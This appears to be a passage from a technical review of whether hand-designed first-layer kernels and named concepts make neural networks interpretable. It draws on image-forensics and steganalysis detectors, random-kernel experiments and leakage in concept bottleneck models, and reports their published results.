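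Bayar and Stamm reported an average accuracy of 99.10% in the first paper and up to 99.97% in 2018. These figures show that the whole network works well but don't isolate the effect of the constraint. In *Design Principles of Convolutional Neural Networks for Multimedia Forensics* (2017), Bayar and Stamm tested constrained layers and fixed high-pass kernels and concluded that different forensic tasks need different designs.

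Chen, Li and Luo (2017), in *Image Processing Operations Identification via Convolutional Neural Network*, got much better results from Bayar and Stamm's network when they imposed the rule only once, before training. They do not explain why. One possible cause is that the correction divides the outer weights by their sum, so if they sum to 0.01, each becomes 100 times larger.

### Ablations with and without expert kernels

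Singh and colleagues changed the first layer of their own steganalysis network, M-CNet, and retrained the layers above it each time. Their test used WOW with 0.5 bits per pixel:

| First-layer kernels | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| One fixed high-pass kernel | 10.8% |
| 30 fixed Gabor kernels | 9.6% |
| 30 fixed SRM kernels | 8.2% |
| 30 learned kernels, random start | 8.1% |
| 30 learned kernels, Gabor start | 7.2% |
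| 30 learned kernels, SRM start | 5.6% |

In a related test, results varied by about 0.4 points between random splits of the data, so most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

The learned kernels had an unusual advantage because Singh and colleagues first trained them in a small separate network to estimate the hidden changes, using pairs of images with and without a message. They then froze the kernels and trained the rest of M-CNet. When they instead trained everything together using only the yes/no labels, the error rate was 8.5%, about the same as with fixed SRM kernels. The best result therefore depended on both the experts' starting values and the extra information about where the message was.

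Chen and colleagues trained a network to distinguish untouched photographs from eleven kinds of processed ones, such as blurred, rotated or compressed images. Its first layer has four kernels, each of which subtracts a pixel from one of its neighbours. With these kernels fixed, the network was 98.75% accurate. When training could adjust them, the final accuracy was similar, but the early stages of training were unstable. Accuracy stayed below 90% when the kernels started from random values, and was lower still without the layer.

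A kernel like (−1, 1) has only two weights, so a network with random starting values could easily represent it, but training failed to find an equally good set of weights. In this experiment, the experts' knowledge helped mainly by providing starting weights that training did not reach by itself.

Kernels that experts designed for one forensic task may not suit another. *Dual-Domain Fusion Convolutional Neural Network for Contrast Enhancement Forensics* (2019) compares six high-pass kernels for detecting changes in contrast. A simple difference between horizontally neighbouring pixels worked better than kernels proposed for other forensic tasks.

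Cozzolino and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of data. They built a network whose weights exactly reproduced a small rich model, then removed the constraints and continued training. They compared it with the original model and with Bayar and Stamm's network, first on 21,600 image patches and then on 460,800. These are the accuracies for three edits that are hard to detect:

| Edit | Training set | Hand-designed model | Bayar and Stamm's network | Model released for training |
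|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint added noise | Small | 85.1% | 51.8% | 88.8% |
| Faint added noise | Large | 84.0% | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| Slight blur | Small | 87.1% | 83.1% | 95.7% |
| Slight blur | Large | 87.6% | 94.6% | 96.6% |
| Light JPEG compression | Small | 90.9% | 63.8% | 92.1% |
| Light JPEG compression | Large | 90.9% | 79.7% | 94.6% |

With little data, Bayar and Stamm's network hardly did better than guessing on faint noise. Its constraint guides training far less than a complete set of expert weights does. More data closed much of the gap, as it did between free and constrained kernels in speech recognition.

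### SRNet and later detectors

*Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), which appeared online in September 2018, presents SRNet, a network that learns all its kernels from random starting values. Fridrich, who had helped create the spatial rich model, was one of SRNet's designers. The network has 12 convolutional blocks and keeps the image at full size through the first seven, because shrinking it would average away the faint noise. According to Chaumont, SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs of training images.

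Singh and colleagues compare SRNet with M-CNet and with a version of Ye-Net that also receives information about which pixels the hiding algorithm was likely to change. These are the error rates at 0.4 bits per pixel:

| Network | WOW | S-UNIWARD | HILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye-Net with extra information | 9.6% | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| SRNet | 8.9% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| M-CNet | 7.6% | 9.1% | 13.9% |

SRNet beat Ye-Net without the expert kernels or the extra information, although Ye-Net was slightly better on the shortest WOW messages. M-CNet's lead over SRNet is less certain. Singh and colleagues say they implemented SRNet themselves, but the S-UNIWARD accuracy they report for it, 89.77%, is identical to the figure SRNet's designers published. The reproduction *Pytorch implementation of SRNet* reached 89.43%.

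SRNet's designers reported that its first seven layers calculate the noise residual. If so, the network learned what experts had been building in, but its version is harder to inspect. An inspector can print an SRM kernel and work out what it ignores, but can't do the same for a calculation spread over seven layers, because no single kernel contains it.

Expert kernels remained useful as starting values. *Efficient feature learning and multi-size image steganalysis based on CNN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes Zhu-Net, which starts with SRM kernels and adjusts them. Adjusting the kernels instead of keeping them fixed lowered the error rate from 13.0% to 11.8% on WOW and from 16.9% to 15.3% on S-UNIWARD, at 0.4 bits per pixel. Chaumont cites a later comparison in which Zhu-Net performed 1–4% better than SRNet.

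*Steganalysis of Image with Adaptively Parametric Activation* (2022) reports that kernels initialized with SRM values kept their large weights in the same positions after training, and treats this as proof that the SRM design is sound. But the kernels may have just stayed near their starting values, as the audio kernels initialized on the mel scale did.

Other successful detectors contain no forensic knowledge in their first layer. In the ALASKA II steganalysis contest, participants took networks trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs and retrained them to find hidden messages. These networks clearly outperformed SRNet.

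Researchers locating edits within an image have mostly kept the hand-designed kernels. *Can We Get Rid of Handcrafted Feature Extractors?* (2024) proposes a network without them, but notes that nearly all other methods for this task combine a hand-designed step with a network built for recognising objects. *Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026) still uses SRM kernels in one branch of its network, alongside a branch that recognises objects.

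The usual argument for residual kernels applies less directly to fully AI-generated images, which have no pasted region whose noise could differ from the rest. A detector has to find a trace that the generator leaves throughout the image. Partly generated images are closer to the older problem of finding a pasted region, and the dual-branch method of 2024 uses noise residuals to locate deepfakes.

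The best first layer may also depend on which fakes a detector is used on. In *Impact of Data Preparation and CNN's First Layer on Performance*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied detectors of artificially coloured photographs. They improved performance on unfamiliar data by combining networks with different first-layer settings.

### What the constraint makes transparent

Bayar and Stamm's constraint prevents the network from using a uniform change in brightness. If someone adds 10 to every pixel, the kernels' scores stay the same, except perhaps at the image's borders. This holds for every image and needs no experiment to confirm. The network could still use the content of the picture, because outlines pass through the layer. If most of the edited training images showed faces, later layers could learn to associate the outline of a face with editing. A second branch that receives the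 ordinary image, as in *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, removes even the guarantee about brightness.

An engineer can describe a residual kernel as computing the error in predicting a pixel from its neighbours, but the kernel is not a criterion for a decision. A sleep scorer can cite a spindle as a reason for choosing N2, whereas a large residual could come from a hidden message, an edit, a sharp outline or ordinary camera noise. An examiner might reasonably testify that the noise in one region differs from the noise around it. No single kernel can make that comparison, because each covers only a few neighbouring pixels. The later layers make it, and the constraint on the first layer does not apply to them.

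The rich models were not meant to supply such reasons either. Their designers chose kernels that would give a classifier useful statistics, and did not expect anyone to read tens of thousands of individual counts. Copying the kernels into a network therefore transfers knowledge that improves accuracy, but no explanation that an examiner already used. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) lists Bayar and Stamm's network among several that give little insight into which traces trigger a detection.

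The ablations do not fill this gap, because they replaced whole first layers and so cannot show which decisions rely on a particular kernel.

Inspecting only the kernels also does not show when a detector will fail. Two networks that both begin with high-pass kernels performed very differently on photographs from a different collection. When Chen and colleagues tested their network this way, its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When Singh and colleagues tested M-CNet, its error rate on WOW at 0.4 bits per pixel rose from 7.6% to 47.3%, close to guessing.

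## What later layers can do with readable kernels

Later layers can combine readable kernels into patterns that no expert would recognise. With enough kernels to combine, image networks whose kernels are frozen at random values become about as accurate as networks that learn every kernel. High accuracy with expert kernels is therefore weak evidence that a network uses them as experts do.

Networks that base their answers on named concepts have a related problem, because a concept's score can carry information its name does not cover. Designers can restrict the later layers, or remove kernels one at a time and measure the effect, but each approach has a drawback or leaves something untested.

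### A weighted sum of kernels is another kernel

A size-one mixing layer takes the kernels' scores at one position and forms weighted sums of them. If it gives kernel v the weight a and kernel w the weight b, the result for three input values is

a·(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃) + b·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) = (av₁ + bw₁)·x₁ + (av₂ + bw₂)·x₂ + (av₃ + bw₃)·x₃

The right-hand side is the score of a single kernel whose weights are a·v + b·w. The two layers together are therefore equivalent to one layer with different kernels.

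For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1) adds up three values, and (1, 0, −1) measures how far the signal falls from the first value to the third. Averaging the two kernels gives (1, 0.5, 0), which does neither. On the values 2, 4, 6, the original kernels score 12 and −4. The average of those scores is 4, which is also the score of (1, 0.5, 0).

A third kernel, (1, −2, 1), responds to dips. Subtracting it from (1, 1, 1) and dividing by three gives (0, 1, 0), which copies the signal. The three kernels are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the other two, so weighted sums of them can produce any kernel of length three. A first layer with these kernels would be easy to read but would not restrict the network.

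Most expert layers have fewer kernels than that. The sleep network has 32 brain-wave kernels with 200 weights each, so a mixture can only be a sum of those 32 waves. But some image-forensics networks have 30 kernels with 25 weights each. If the weights in each kernel sum to zero and 24 of the kernels are independent, mixing can produce every zero-sum kernel of that size. It cannot produce any other kind, because mixing cannot restore information that every kernel removes, which in this case is uniform brightness.

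### What the zeroing step changes

The equivalence is exact only if nothing happens between the two layers. In the sleep network, Niknazar and Mednick set negative scores to zero before the mixing layer. The kernel that the mixture is equivalent to then depends on which scores are positive:

| Positive scores | Equivalent kernel for the half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|
| Both | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Only that of (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
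| Only that of (1, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) |

On the stretch 2, 4, 6, the score of −4 becomes zero and the mixture gives 6 instead of 4. On any one stretch the mixture still acts as a single kernel, but that kernel depends on which scores are positive, and 40 kernels allow up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations of positive and negative scores.

Later layers need not treat the kernels separately after the zeroing step. If a layer contains both a kernel and its negative, such as (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), subtracting the second kernel's zeroed score from the first's restores the first kernel's original score, and the simple algebra applies again.

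Niknazar and Mednick's network has no zeroing step between the mixing layer and the convolutional layer after it, so the two layers are equivalent to one. Each of the convolutional layer's 64 kernels in effect computes a weighted sum of the 40 kernel scores at three neighbouring positions. The mixing layer's 256 sums have no fixed meaning, because many different sets of sums would give the same output. An inspector tracing how the network uses a Gabor kernel should first multiply the two layers' weights together.

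### Frozen random kernels

If later layers can build the kernels they need, a network should be accurate even when its own kernels are random. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) tested this on networks that classify photographs. They froze all kernels wider than one pixel at their random starting values, in every layer, not only the first. They trained everything else, including the size-one mixing layers.

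The first experiments used standard networks and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Freezing lowered accuracy by only 1.6–1.9 percentage points in networks where mixing layers follow the wider kernels, but by at least 16 points in the others. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the losses were 3–8 points with mixing layers and 35 points without them.

Standard networks have other steps between the kernels and the mixing layer, so the algebra applies to them only approximately. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore built a version without such steps. They replaced each layer of 3×3 kernels with a larger set of kernels and a mixing layer that reduces their scores to the original number of outputs. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, from one training run each:

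| Kernels per output of the mixing layer | Random kernels, frozen | Learned kernels |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing layer | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| 128 | 72.3% | – |

As the set of kernels grew, the gap to ordinary training shrank from 35 points to almost nothing. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights for each input from the previous layer, so if a layer has as many outputs as inputs, nine random kernels per output can produce any kernel the layer could have learned. This may be why eight per output were nearly enough.

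A zeroing step between the kernels and the mixing layer made little difference to this result. On CIFAR-10, with 64 kernels per output, random kernels reached 92.8% with the step and learned ones 93.4%. Without it, random kernels reached 91.7% and learned ones 91.2%.

Larger kernels were harder to replace with random ones. Trained 9×9 kernels have most of their variation near the centre, whereas random ones vary equally everywhere, so the network needed more mixing to match the trained kernels. The kernels for brain waves and speech are much longer, and there are too few of them to build every shape. Random kernels might do much worse there, but Gavrikov and Keuper tested only images.

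An experimenter could easily run a similar control on the sleep network by freezing the Gabor kernels at random frequencies and widths and training the remaining layers. Niknazar and Mednick's ablation does not provide this control, because it used free kernels that training could adjust. For a DNA network, the equivalent would be to use motifs with their positions shuffled.

Singh and colleagues came close to such a control with their network for detecting hidden messages. Fixed Gabor kernels, which have no link to forensics, reduced errors about half as much as the fixed forensic kernels did, so about half of the benefit did not require forensic knowledge.

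Without a control like this, there are at least two possible reasons why a network with expert kernels is accurate. The kernels may detect what experts look for, or they may be a varied set of patterns that later layers use to build something else.

### Leakage through named concepts

Some designers place the experts' terms closer to the decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first score named concepts, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray, and then calculate the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. An expert who reads the scores should therefore see everything the answer depends on.

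But the scores are usually probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose one species of bird typically scores 0.91 for "striped wing" and another 0.97. A person would read both as yes, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this leakage with handwritten digits. Their network had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, using only its scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both was always no, and the network should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image looks like a 4, which differs between, say, a 7 and a 0. They had trained the concept scores before the odd-or-even task, so the leakage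 did not come from training the two parts together.

Leakage was stronger when the list of concepts was incomplete. In a second experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. If exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third number, so the true concept labels allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The network reached 0.999 because its scores for the first two numbers also contained information about the third. An extra unlabeled unit, meant to hold the missing concept, did not reliably hold it.

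*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a related mismatch in bird photographs. Maps of the pixels that mattered for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. These maps have the usual weaknesses of gradient-based methods, so the evidence is less direct than that from the digit experiment.

A fixed first-layer kernel cannot leak in quite this way, because its score always measures the match with one waveform. But it scores every stretch of the recording, including those where no expert would see a spindle. Later layers can use these low scores, just as the digit network used the "is a 4" score on images of other digits.

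Accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two networks that both identified the concepts and the answer in artificial images with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the concept scores with the true labels. One network lost nothing and the other lost 67 percentage points, because its final layer depended on information that the labels do not contain. They also propose a direct measure:

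leakage = [I(score; answer) − I(label; answer)] / H(answer)

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the score or the label reduces it. A negative result counts as zero.

Low leakage does not guarantee that a network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.002 for one design and 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. The first design scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from the concepts.

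The mixing algebra also applies to many recent concept bottlenecks, which calculate concept scores as weighted sums of a ready-made list of numbers describing an image. The answer is a weighted sum of those scores, so a single layer without the concepts could replace both layers. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that such networks still classify more than 85% of images correctly when the "concepts" are random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

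### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy on concepts unrelated to the answer back down to nearly 50%. Each rounded concept passes on only one bit, but that bit can be wrong, and many bits together can carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

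Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise a score for differing from a target that depends only on the concept's label. For a yes/no concept, the targets are 3 and −3, so two images with the same label should get nearly the same score. To measure leakage, they left some attributes out of the concept list and calculated how much of the uncertainty about them the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts explain:

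| Images | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

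The penalty removed the leakage completely only for simple objects. There, the listed concepts provide little information about the answer, and accuracy collapsed without the leaked information. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced accuracy by three points and left nearly all of the leakage in place.

Tapli and colleagues add a zeroing step to stop the layers from merging, and report that accuracy then depends on the choice of concepts. But in their method section, this step comes before the concept scores, so the layer that produces the scores can still merge with the final layer. Zeroing steps also do not prevent leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues' digit network had them and still leaked.

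*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a network that models how concepts depend on each other, and tests it by shuffling the concept labels between images and retraining. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a network that still classifies well must be using other information, a problem called leakage. The new network showed no sign of leakage, while an older one that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly. The same test would suit any network with named kernels.

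*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a network without leakage was 47.6% accurate, while one with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%. The second network's training penalized wrong answers when it received the true concept values, which taught the final layer to use them. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same as in the network without leakage, compared with 4.5 between two networks without leakage trained from different random starts.

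These results show that a network can use its concepts sensibly and still use other information. The 26-point gain in accuracy comes from that other information, so for many birds the 22 concepts alone would not explain why the network got the species right. Espinosa Zarlenga considers a partial explanation useful, and it may be enough for a user who wants to correct the network's mistakes. A doctor checking whether the network relied on an artefact would need to know what the other 500 units contribute.

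### Restricting the later layers

ExplaiNN and EEG-CosNet apply the strictest limit on mixing by giving each kernel its own path to the output and adding up the results. No kernel can then change another's contribution, but the network also can't model interactions between different patterns.

A sparse layer can still mix its inputs, but a penalty sets most of its weights to zero. If a decision uses five concepts out of 500, a person can check all five and know that the other 495 have no direct effect. But the five scores can still leak information, and even a sum of two kernels can be a new pattern, such as (1, 0.5, 0). Harder tasks also need more concepts. Wang and Paschke (2026) warn in *Concept Flow Models* that as the number of concepts approaches the number of values describing each image, even random concepts allow high accuracy. For the same reason, three independent kernels can be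 combined to produce every kernel of length three.

Wang and Paschke therefore replace the single final layer with a decision tree in which each branching point uses its own small set of concepts. A tree might first separate animals from vehicles and only then use concepts such as "whiskers". They report that the tree is as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck with the same number of concepts, and that it benefits less from random concepts. The tree mainly limits how many concepts can influence each answer, and does not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after.

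Simple later layers can make the earlier ones less faithful. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of two yes/no scores cannot express this rule, so training can reduce the error only by distorting the scores. In seven of nine comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage on tasks that a weighted sum cannot solve than on tasks that it can.

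Fixed kernels cannot adapt in this way, so a later layer that is too simple lowers accuracy instead. Trainable kernels may change until they no longer match the patterns they are named after. ExplaiNN showed both effects when its motifs were first frozen and then made trainable.

Restricting the later layers makes accuracy more informative about the kernels. In Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet test, random kernels reached only 37.9% accuracy without a mixing layer. If expert kernels did well in a network where random ones did poorly, their shapes would have to be useful for the task.

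### Removing kernels one at a time

Testing a kernel by removing it requires no change to the network's design, so the original network keeps its accuracy. The test directly measures how much the trained network's output depends on that kernel for the inputs tested. The sleep network would need only 40 tests, one per kernel. But to detect kernels that are near-copies of each other, the experimenter would also have to remove groups of kernels. Testing every pair would take 780 runs for the sleep network and about 371,000 for the 862 motifs of the DNA network tiSFM.

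A large effect is also ambiguous. In the half-and-half mixture, removing (1, 0, −1) turns the combined kernel (1, 0.5, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and removing (1, 1, 1) turns it into (0.5, 0, −0.5). Either removal could cause many errors, so both kernels would appear essential even though the network was using a third pattern made from the two.

The test that Parisini and colleagues used on concepts could help here. For the sleep network, an experimenter could keep the spindle kernel's scores where an expert has marked a spindle and set them to zero everywhere else. If the network still recognised N2 as well as before, the faint scores outside spindles would not be necessary for recognising it. If it recognised much less N2, either it had been using the kernel to detect something that scorers do not call a spindle, or the sudden absence of faint scores had disrupted the later layers. Retraining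 those layers on the edited scores would help separate the two explanations, but the result would describe a different network from the one in use.
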